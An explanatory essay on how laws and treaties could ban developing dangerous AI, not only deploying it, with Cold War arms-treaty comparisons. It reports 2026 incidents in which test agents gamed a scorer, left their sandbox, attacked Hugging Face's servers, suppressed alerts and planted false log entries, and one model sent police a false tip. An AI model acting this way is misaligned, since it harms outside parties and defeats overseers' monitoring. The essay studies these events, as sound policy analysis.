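# Banning the Development of Dangerous AI Systems: Scope and Enforcement

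## What it means to ban development as well as deployment

A ban on AI development is a law or treaty that forbids making certain AI systems, whether or not anyone sells or releases them. A ban on deployment allows a company to build the same systems but forbids making them available. Development here covers everything before use: research, training, fine-tuning and testing. Deployment can be external, when customers or the public get access, or internal, when only the developer's staff do.

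In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) compared American and European frameworks and found that existing rules concentrate on external deployment. The best-known calls for a ban on development concern superintelligence, a loose term for AI far better than humans at nearly every mental task. To write such a ban, lawmakers must describe a system that does not exist yet and decide at what point in its development the offence begins.

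### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. It contains a neural network, a web of simple calculating units. Engineers store the strength of each connection between units as a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve the model's outputs. Developers also write the code that lays out the network, feeds it data and adjusts the weights. Someone who steals only the code still has to pay for the training, but someone with a copy of the weights can run the model almost at once. Running a trained model is called inference. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

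Before the final training run, teams collect and clean data and run many experiments to learn which designs deserve a full-scale attempt, and this research takes most of the money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. These figures count dollars, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs' share of the actual calculation is probably somewhat higher. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, reported direct measurements for Olmo 3, a family of much smaller models. Final runs took about 1.5 million of 8.34 million chip-hours, and the other 82% went to experiments, failed runs and searches for good settings.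 A law that counts only the final run therefore leaves out most of the computing, including the months in which a team learns how to build the model.

The next stage is the main training run, or pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples. This takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. During the run, the software keeps many instances of the weights on different chips and saves numerous checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights at a given moment. The developer therefore has many copies of a partly trained model well before the run ends, and can load and run any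 of them.

Fine-tuning then adapts the model to particular uses. Developers train it further on selected examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the software rewards good ones. For the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, generating those answers took 87% of the energy used in the reinforcement learning and related fine-tuning specific to that version. Morrison and colleagues describe this workload as functionally identical to large-scale inference, so an inspector who sees chips running inference cannot rule out training.

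Developers alternate between fine-tuning a model and testing it. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will perform or what harm it can do in the world, and new capabilities sometimes emerge without warning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could let a dangerous capability go unnoticed.

Developers often start using a system internally while they are still developing it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that Anthropic gave staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late-stage training. Employees may get a version with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and a developer can let such a model read the company's private code or launch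 training runs. Kwon and Casper quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Claude's "very active role" in designing its successor.

External release comes last. The developer may keep the weights on its own machines and sell access over the internet, or it may publish the weights for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall them.

### Where each kind of ban begins

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S.2938), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, defines "deploy" as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system "outside the custody of the developer". The bill prohibits anyone from deploying a system trained with more than 10^26 operations unless the developer takes part in a Department of Energy testing programme and gives the department what it requests, which can include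 code and weights. Under the bill's definition, a company could have thousands of employees use such a model in-house for years without deploying it.

The bill's text provides some limited means of enforcing the ban against systems that stay with their developer, although Kwon and Casper conclude that it provides none. Anyone who designs or owns a covered system for use in commerce must join the programme, and the definition includes taking steps to start a training run. The minimum fine of $1 million a day applies to refusing to take part as well as to unlawful deployment. The main weakness is detection, because the department can request weights only from a developer it knows about, and a purely internal system has no customers to complain or outside researchers to probe it. Kwon and Casper expect that a breach could go on for years unless an employee reported it.

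Other American texts separate development from deployment in nearly the same way. California's SB 53, as published by the legal database Counsel Stack, defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, has the same exclusion, so a developer could give an outside laboratory the model for testing without that counting as deployment. California does require large developers to report summaries of the risks from internal use to the state, but they may keep using the model.

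A ban on development applies before deployment. The offence could begin with an experiment, the launch of the main training run, or the first checkpoint that has a forbidden ability. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that favours a halt, argues for stopping dangerous models before training because training takes far more chips than running the finished model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which few sites can house, but a handful can run it. Once a dangerous model exists, enforcers would have to watch every small cluster capable of running it. Ordering the developer to delete the model would not remove this problem, because the developer could not prove to a suspicious rival that every checkpoint and copy was gone. Tamper-proof logs offer limited assurance, since someone might extract the weights by measuring the hardware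 as it runs, and the developer would be best placed to do so.

Barnett also points out that nobody knows before training what capabilities a system will have. This uncertainty supports acting early, but it also creates the main drawback of doing so, because a ban that applies before training will stop some models that would have turned out harmless. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, accept that their own proposal would give up beneficial AI capabilities. Much of the disagreement is about whether dangerous models can be contained. Rules on deployment, including internal use, may be enough if a developer can keep a dangerous model secure and regulators can monitor how the developer's staff use it, but they come too late if the weights leak or the model does harm from inside the company.

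### Four ways to define the banned system

A law can define the systems it covers by what they can do. S.2938 defines artificial superintelligence this way, although the bill uses the definition to direct studies rather than to impose a ban. The term means AI that can work autonomously for long stretches towards broad objectives, match or exceed humans across most domains, and potentially modify itself in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control. A system qualifies if it has all of these traits or if someone could "easily" modify it to have them. A capability definition has the advantage of covering dangerous systems regardless of how much money or ingenuity went into building them. To prove a breach, though, an enforcer needs a working model and trustworthy test results. Proving that a system could be "easily" modified may require an expert to try the modification, which comes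 close to building the forbidden system. None of this evidence exists before the model does. Developers' results from smaller models allow a forecast, but models have shown unexpected capabilities before, so a forecast is a weak basis for a conviction.

Purpose is easier to establish in advance. If the offence is trying to build superintelligence, memos, investor presentations and testimony can prove it before training begins. Such evidence is abundant now because many leading companies state the goal openly, but it would become scarcer under a ban. A company's lawyers could have it describe the same training run as work on a better office assistant, and the description might be true, since one run can serve both purposes. A purpose test would also not cover a developer that builds superintelligence unintentionally.

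Training compute replaces these judgements with a number. The arithmetic is simple:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at peak, and Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training. At 30%, a cluster of 100,000 H100s reaches 10^26 operations in about 39 days, and a cluster of 10,000 takes almost 13 months. An enforcer who knows the number of chips and the length of the run can estimate an upper limit on the operations used without inspecting the model. The developer can make the same calculation beforehand, so both can know whether a planned run would be unlawful. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10^24 operations, which the smaller cluster would pass in about four days.

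A training-compute threshold is only a proxy for danger. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability, and Barnett puts estimates of the reduction at between 3 and 60 times a year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3 × 10^25 after one year at the slowest rate and under 2 × 10^24 at the fastest, so a fixed threshold would soon be too high. Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer when it is used, which adds nothing to its training compute. In distillation, they train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions successes with as few as 1,000 examples. A threshold's coverage also depends on which compute the law counts. The U.S. House of Representatives bill counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run, but it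 does not mention preliminary experiments, where Olmo 3's developers spent most of their chip-hours.

A ban can also apply to an activity, such as research into more efficient training. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) proposes identifying and banning the most dangerous lines of algorithmic research, and monitoring the computers and work of AI researchers. Doing the research would itself break the ban, so an enforcer could act before a system exists. But the enforcer would need to know what people are working on, and much research happens in notebooks, conversations and small experiments that look like any others. The banned research is also hard to define, because a method that makes training more efficient for a medical model may do the same for a forbidden one.

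### Which verbs a ban uses

Who can be liable depends on whether a law bans developing a model or only deploying it. Suppose a fictional company, Tarn Labs, trains a forbidden model in a rented data centre and keeps it for its own staff. If the law bans only deployment, in the sense used in S.2938, nobody at Tarn has broken it. If Tarn later sells access, the company becomes liable, and perhaps so do the managers who approved the sale.

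A law that bans development as well as deployment covers the executives who order a training run and the engineers who carry it out, even if the model is never deployed. Depending on the drafting, it may also cover people who prepare the data or test the checkpoints. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Sanders and Casar, uses the phrase "develop or deploy" and applies to any person or entity.

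A ban on possessing a dangerous model also covers people who had no part in making it. The data centre's owner has checkpoints on its disks, a departed engineer may have a copy at home, and a competitor may have bought stolen weights. Possession is easier to enforce against because investigators only have to find the file, not work out who trained it. But unless the ban requires that the holder knew about the file, the data centre's owner would be liable for any banned model its customers store.

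The word "research" extends liability to work done before the training run. A scientist who improved Tarn's training method two years earlier, and left before the run began, could now be in breach. So could a university colleague who helped with the experiments. "Fund" extends the law to people who may have had no technical role, such as Tarn's investors, its bank, and a foundation that paid for the colleague's post. Tracing funding may be the easiest way to find a secret project. But investors usually fund a company rather than a particular model, so a fair statute would have to specify how much an investor needed to know to be liable.

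### The October 2025 statement

The most prominent public call for a development ban, the *Statement on Superintelligence* published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute in October 2025, leaves almost all of these questions open. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that should not be lifted until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, as well as "strong public buy-in". Early signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry and Meghan, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 71,000 people have since signed.

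The statement itself does not define superintelligence. The paragraph of context above it comes closest to a definition when it refers to systems that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is a much higher bar than the one in the bill by Sanders and Casar, which covers systems that match humans across a broad range of tasks. A model as capable as people in many fields would be illegal under that bill but allowed under the institute's wording.

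The statement also does not define where development begins. Bloomberg reported the demand as a ban until the technology "can be deployed safely", but the text concerns development and does not mention deployment. The signatories do not name a body to judge whether scientists agree, or specify how to measure public support, which might mean opinion polls, a vote in one legislature or the consent of many countries. Some of this vagueness is deliberate. The institute calls the statement succinct and wants it to show how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence, and a longer text would have lost signatures. Scher and colleagues present their draft agreement as one way the prohibition could work in practice.

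The condition about scientific consensus creates a problem that better drafting would not solve, because scientists learn how AI systems behave largely by building and testing them. The prohibition must either allow the experiments that lead towards superintelligence, which are much of the work it is meant to stop, or leave scientists to reach their consensus from weaker systems and from theory.

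## The OpenAI agent break-in of July 2026: harm before release

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it take many actions, such as running code, without a person approving each one. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that month that the most capable model involved was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

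### What the agents did

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. OpenAI ran the exercises to learn what its models could do and what safeguards they would need before release. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards so that refusals would not hide a model's abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

The best outside count comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried it out with Greenblatt, a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 8 July. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt estimated in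 the report that GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The prototype was the main model in the attack.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company's logs of the attack contain more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruders had altered public models or datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, adds that agents gained administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's computer clusters.

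No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face. METR found that the agents' main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. Of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack fell outside their task but continued anyway, while others declined to take part. The attack did not improve their scores, because the scorer did not contain the check they were trying to defeat.

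### How long discovery took

The first signs came two months earlier, while OpenAI was still training the prototype. An agent left a note for other agents on 12 May, and in late May an OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not know what that team's observations meant. They repaired the affected system, which happened to wipe the message board, and let the tests resume.

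Agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, 68 days after the first note and the same day agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI's staff made the connection to Hugging Face the next day, nine days after its agents had broken in.

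METR could check only part of this history. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, which supplied the data, set the dates under review and could remove non-public information from the report. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use for its experiments. The agreed scope excluded the May incidents, the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. The figures for the attack on Hugging Face therefore have some independent support, but the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself.

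### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. The first is unfair competition, based partly on allegedly misleading statements by OpenAI about the safety of its testing. The second is public nuisance, on the grounds that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

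Both claims rest on laws that apply to any business, and neither requires a product to have gone on sale. If they succeed, California will have applied its laws to AI development without a statute that bans any of it. However, the claim about misleading statements would fail against a developer that had promised nothing about safety.

The fines would be small. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so each would owe about $200,000 if a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, or $1.75 million if it counted each of the 700 attacking agents. A court order could matter much more. The state wants one requiring OpenAI to monitor its models and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). It also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, but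 it has not asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing such models.

### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's spokesperson, quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), responded that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic's disclosures partly support this claim. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found incidents involving three models, including an internal research model. The earliest incident dated from April, about three months before the review.

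On 9 October Anthropic reported further cases, which it considered much less serious. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a model that ran commands on a university's server to finish a calculation, and others that submitted real forms, including one on a government site. Another model obtained data from a state agency without paying the fee. An Anthropic researcher was using that model for work, so rules that covered only formal tests would not have applied.

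The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic was already selling. On 18 July, while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police website marked the tip as spam and that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. Anthropic had found the tip on 28 September, and has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. On the day of the report, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, Trump administration officials said they now required AI companies to notify parties affected by such incidents.

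### Which rule would have applied

A ban on release would not have applied to OpenAI's prototype. The agents reached other people's computers, but OpenAI kept the model and let no outsider use it, so it had not deployed the model in the sense of S.2938. The lawful release of GPT-5.6 Sol does not change this, because the copies that took part were OpenAI's own test agents. A release rule might lead to more tests of this kind, because to learn how well a model can hack before approving it, a regulator needs someone to run the model with its refusals reduced.

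A rule on internal use and testing fits the events much better. It could require isolation, live monitoring and prompt reports to anyone affected. But it would have to cover training as well. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype. Agents act during reinforcement learning, so they can do damage before there is a finished model to test. A rule that applied only from the formal evaluation in July would have started about two months late.

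Although a bill in Congress cites the break-in, a ban on developing superintelligence would probably not have covered the prototype. The Future of Life Institute describes superintelligence as able to outperform all humans at nearly every mental task, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the prototype could do this. A compute threshold would have covered it more easily. A model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol almost certainly exceeds the limit of 10^24 operations that Scher and colleagues propose. That limit would also have stopped every other model of that size, regardless of its behaviour.

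### Barnett's case for acting before training

Barnett uses hardware and copying to argue for acting before training. The argument concerns "catastrophically dangerous" models, which include any model that could cause catastrophic harm directly, substantially help to build one that could, or be modified to do either.

Training a model takes far more chips than running a copy of it, and this gap matters most when the model can do AI research. If one copy runs on eight chips, a training cluster of 10,000 chips could run 1,250 copies of the model it had just produced. Those copies could find more efficient training methods just by running, so the next dangerous model would need fewer chips and might escape a limit on training.

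Copying is also easy. An ordinary one-gigabit connection can transfer a terabyte, about the size of the largest open models' weights, in a little over two hours. The leading closed models may be bigger, but even ten terabytes would take less than a day. A thief may not need the final file, since training leaves other copies.

The break-in also illustrates the problem of proving deletion, which Barnett calls unsolved. OpenAI said in July that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it, but it did not mention deleting it. Anyone with the key can decrypt it. Even if OpenAI had said it deleted the model, no inspector could have confirmed that every copy was gone. Barnett concludes that the existence of a catastrophically dangerous model should lead at least to monitoring everything its developer runs and watching for leaks. Forbidding the training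 run would avoid the need for this monitoring and for proof of deletion.

The deletion problem is most serious between rival states. A domestic regulator can question employees under oath, search offices and protect whistleblowers, and may reasonably accept less than proof. The US and Chinese governments cannot do those things in each other's territory. Barnett acknowledges that this kind of monitoring is less useful to governments willing to accept lower assurance. He also acknowledges that the gap between training and running a model reflects current methods and could narrow.

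### The reply: better containment

The simplest objection to a ban is that the 2026 incidents show careless testing. OpenAI already used software to monitor the models' written reasoning during many of its training runs, but not during these tests. It estimates that the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later experiment, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Bonta similarly blamed a company culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and dismissed talk of "rogue AI systems run amok".

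This explains the break-in well. Isolation failed and OpenAI missed warnings for weeks, but fixing these problems doesn't require it to stop building models. Monitoring doesn't have to spoil the tests, because a developer can turn off a model's refusals and still watch what it does.

The evidence for the remedies is weaker than the evidence for the failures. OpenAI made its estimates after the event, about its own product, and METR did not examine the safeguards. A hundredfold reduction, applied crudely to the 700 attackers, would still leave seven. That might have been too few to sustain the attack, but one agent was enough to start the message board. Monitors can also fail. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. In roughly 7% of the transcripts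 it evaluated, METR found false entries that agents had planted while experimenting with ways to hide their actions. The examples METR saw were small and easy to spot, but a regulator who relied on a developer's logs would need to know that agents had tried to alter them.

Rules on testing would also depend heavily on what developers choose to report. Hugging Face noticed the break-in because it was the victim, but the Philadelphia police did not notice the false tip. California's figure of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI, and Bonta's office says it still does not know the full extent because the company has not answered its detailed questions. Barnett recommends mandatory reporting of capabilities and incidents, and possibly resident inspectors. These measures would help whether or not a ban followed.

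### What better containment leaves unanswered

Testing rules that worked nearly every time might be good enough for a model like the prototype, because Hugging Face could close the security hole, replace the stolen credentials and carry on. For a model that could cause a catastrophe, the rules would have to work at every site that had a copy, for as long as the copy existed, and one theft could put the model beyond any regulator's reach. This part of Barnett's argument still holds despite the reply, the problem of convincing a rival state that a dangerous model is gone also remains, and neither depends on OpenAI having been careless.

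Both apply only to models that are dangerous enough, however, and someone has to identify those before training. OpenAI's reaction shows how hard that is. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold while it tested smaller ones for signs of the same behaviour. The break-in offers little guidance on what a law should use instead of a developer's judgement. The prototype was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it drove the attack while Sol accounted for about a twentieth of the activity. Part of that difference may come from how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched, but a limit based on size would have treated the two models alike.

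## Two weapons treaties that banned development

In the spring of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed two weapons treaties that explicitly banned development. The Biological Weapons Convention, which is open to every state, forbids developing germ weapons of any kind. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which bound only the two countries, forbade developing certain defences against nuclear missiles. The convention did not provide for inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale. The ABM Treaty did not restrict research, and its American negotiators interpreted its ban on development as starting at the stage the other side could observe.

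### A ban defined by purpose

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons in war, but a state could still make and store them. The 1972 convention banned that too. In Article I, the parties promise "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" the banned items, so a state can break the convention years before it has a usable weapon. The word "retain" also makes existing stocks unlawful, and Article II requires the parties to destroy them or divert them to peaceful use.

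The convention covers any microbe or toxin if a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease or protecting people against it, doesn't justify the type or amount held. It doesn't list forbidden germs. Lawyers call this a general-purpose criterion, because the ban depends on what someone wants the material for. Tuzmukhamedov describes it as a test of type, quantity and purpose in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*. For example, a laboratory may keep a small culture of anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but a government would struggle to justify a tonne. The convention also bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

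The criterion applies to agents and toxins whatever their origin or method of production, so it covers organisms made with techniques unknown in 1972. As of January 2021, the parties had not needed to amend the text. The weakness of a purpose test is that an investigator who finds a culture of anthrax, or a tank that could grow one, still has to show what it is for.

### Why the convention names neither research nor inspectors

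Article I does not mention research. Doctors and vaccine makers have to study dangerous germs, and Article X encourages states to share equipment and knowledge for peaceful work on them. Tuzmukhamedov takes the permitted purposes to include research into vaccines, antidotes and protective gear, and concludes that the convention does not ban researching or developing defences against biological weapons.

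Much of that work is equally useful to an attacker. Scientists designing a vaccine or an air filter may need to know how a germ infects people, how long it survives in the air and how much of it causes disease. Banning the research itself would have stopped the defensive work too, and banning only research with hostile intent would have required evidence of how the scientists meant to use their results.

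Production poses the same problem. *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (Leitenberg, 1996) quotes a 1963 American intelligence estimate that found no Soviet factory for mass-producing biological weapons and no evidence of a stockpile. But the analysts warned that research laboratories and existing vaccine plants could supply the agents in quantity, and they thought the Soviet defensive programme could lead to an offensive capability.

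Inspections might have reduced this uncertainty, but the Soviet Union would not consider them on its territory until the second half of the 1980s. The United States had less reason than usual to insist on them. President Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, before there was any treaty, and ordered American stocks destroyed, so signing a convention without inspections did not require the country to give up a weapon it wanted.

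The convention therefore relies on consultation between the parties. If that fails, a state can complain to the United Nations Security Council, which may investigate. This procedure offered little against the Soviet Union, the country that mattered most, because it had a veto on the council. In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange information each year about their laboratories and defensive programmes, but the agreement was politically rather than legally binding. Later negotiations on a binding verification protocol failed.

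### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1946, as a Russian deputy foreign minister acknowledged in 1992. But according to Leitenberg, it set up most of the institutes and laboratories that breached the convention only after the treaty came into being. By then the United States had destroyed its stocks and dismantled most of its research programme. The convention may have made cheating more attractive, since a secret arsenal was more useful against a rival that had given up its own.

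At the 1986 review conference, the Soviet ambassador said that the country possessed no banned agents or weapons and did no research or development aimed at producing them. In October 1987, the Soviet government declared five military laboratories under the new information exchange. It did not reveal that a second network of laboratories, run by nominally civilian agencies, was also heavily involved in the programme.

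The United States had accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention in its annual reports since 1984, but it could not force an admission. The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 and described the civilian network. President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who denied that any programme existed. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, conceded "a lag in implementing" the convention only in January 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

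American officials later concluded that the violation had lasted until at least March 1992, about 20 years after the treaty was signed and 17 after it took effect. They described a massive programme that produced agents, turned them into weapons and stockpiled them. Anatoly Kuntsevich, the Russian general whom Yeltsin put in charge of ending the programme, admitted clear violations but denied that there had been stockpiles, saying the agents do not keep for long. Even after a confession, outsiders could not establish how far the programme had gone.

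Yeltsin banned the work by decree in April 1992, and that September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites. Visitors to Russia in 1993 and 1994 found substantial facilities that had links to the military and no commercial purpose. Two more defectors, in 1992 and 1993, provided much of the information behind continuing Western doubts. By May 1996, Russia had still not let Western visitors into its military biological laboratories.

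The convention did give Britain and the United States a promise to hold Russia to, and the U.S. Senate made some aid to Russia conditional on a commitment to keep its arms control agreements. But the legal standard mattered only once an insider had supplied the facts, and Pasechnik did not defect until about 14 years after the convention entered into force.

### The ABM Treaty: a ban that began at field testing

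The ABM Treaty limited interceptors meant to shoot down long-range nuclear missiles. Each superpower relied on its ability to strike back to deter an attack. A nationwide defence in one country would have weakened the other's deterrent and encouraged it to build more missiles. The treaty therefore forbade nationwide defences and allowed each country only two small defensive sites, which a 1974 protocol reduced to one.

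Article V went further for systems that a country could move or expand quickly. The parties agreed not to "develop, test, or deploy" defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles. They could still develop and test fixed, land-based systems at agreed test ranges. Space-based systems needed stricter treatment because they would inherently cover a whole country. Prototypes would also have brought each side closer to leaving the treaty and deploying a shield before the other could respond.

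To verify compliance, each country relied on its national technical means, which are tools for monitoring another state from outside its territory. Tuzmukhamedov's examples include seismic and space technologies and long-range radars. Each side also promised not to interfere with these tools or deliberately conceal activities in ways that hampered verification, according to *ABM Treaty*, a summary by the nuclear security nonprofit NTI.

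Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in 1972 that the ban on development applied once a prototype or "breadboard" model (a rough working assembly of the parts) left the laboratory for field testing. Design work and laboratory tests remained lawful, partly because satellites and other national technical means could not check them. Soviet negotiators appeared to accept this interpretation, but the two sides never wrote it into a formal definition.

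Some Americans later wanted a looser line. *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, treats drawing the line at field testing as the restrictive option. It cites other testimony suggesting that a party could develop a system up to deployment. On that view, the verb "develop" would have added almost nothing to the ban.

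The main advantage of drawing the line at outdoor activity is that a breach can be photographed. The clearest Soviet violation of the treaty was a large early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country and facing outward, because one deep inside could help to direct a national defence. American intelligence spotted the radar in 1983, while it was still under construction, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and agreed to take it down. The radar broke the rules on deployment rather than development, but the case shows that a state could detect a forbidden building much earlier than a forbidden culture of bacteria.

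### The dispute over space weapons

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a defence that could destroy Soviet missiles in flight. The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), explored lasers and other weapons in space. Under the usual understanding of Article V, the United States could research such weapons but not field-test them.

On 6 October 1985 the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced on television that the treaty allowed the development and testing of systems based on new physical concepts. *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative* (Harbour, 1989) recounts that the news surprised the secretary of state, George Shultz. Smith said that the new reading would make the treaty "a dead letter". Eight days after McFarlane's announcement, Shultz presented a compromise in which the administration considered the broad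 reading legally correct but would run SDI under the narrow one. *SDI and the ABM Treaty* (Irish, 1986) reports that Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, called this restraint temporary. Perle also agreed that the broad reading would allow the Soviet Union to develop and test the same kinds of weapon.

Both camps accepted that research was lawful and that deploying a space-based system was not. They disagreed about whether a system could be developed and tested if it used technology that did not exist in 1972. Under the narrow reading, Article V banned the development and testing of any space-based defence. Under the broad reading, it covered only the kinds of component in use when the treaty was signed, so SDI's lasers could be developed and tested.

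Much of the legal argument concerned a phrase in Article II, which defined an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, treated the list as part of the definition, so a laser would fall outside it. Harbour answers that the comma before "currently" makes the list a description of the systems of 1972, and that "currently" would be unnecessary if the list were complete.

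Sofaer's better argument came from Agreed Statement D, a note attached to the treaty. It required the two countries to discuss limits on any future systems "based on other physical principles". If the treaty already covered such systems, the note seemed to add nothing. *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement* (De Tar, 1988) gives the traditional reply that the note dealt with fixed land-based systems, so a country could develop and test a ground-based laser but needed the other's agreement before deploying one. The note also refers to "ABM systems" built on new principles, which would make no sense if only the 1972 components could form an ABM system.

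The negotiating record mostly supports the narrow reading as well. In August 1971 Washington instructed its negotiators to seek a ban on developing and testing futuristic mobile systems. The Americans dropped an explicit reference to new devices only after a Soviet negotiator, Victor Karpov, agreed that the Soviet wording covered "any type of present or future components". The best evidence for the broad reading is that Soviet officials kept objecting to limits on future systems that autumn. Harbour attributes these objections to disagreement over fixed land-based lasers and to Soviet worries about protecting ordinary air defences.

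The Senate had understood the treaty the same way. De Tar notes that James Buckley, one of only two senators to vote against it, did so because it would prevent the United States from developing a laser defence in space. Irish, writing before the government had released the negotiating record, found the text ambiguous but still thought the narrow reading was probably right. With the record available, the case for that reading is strong. As John Rhinelander, the American delegation's legal adviser, pointed out, it is also hard to see why the Soviet Union would have accepted a permanent ban on the technology it was good at while leaving the Americans free to develop what they were good at.

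In 1987 and 1988, Congress settled the matter in practice by refusing to fund tests outside the narrow reading. The Defense Department could still argue over individual experiments. For Zenith Star, a planned laser test in space, it maintained that firing at a rocket would not count as testing a missile defence, partly because the rocket would be accelerating downward instead of upward. Even a test that everyone could observe might therefore lead to a dispute about definitions.

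### What each line allowed

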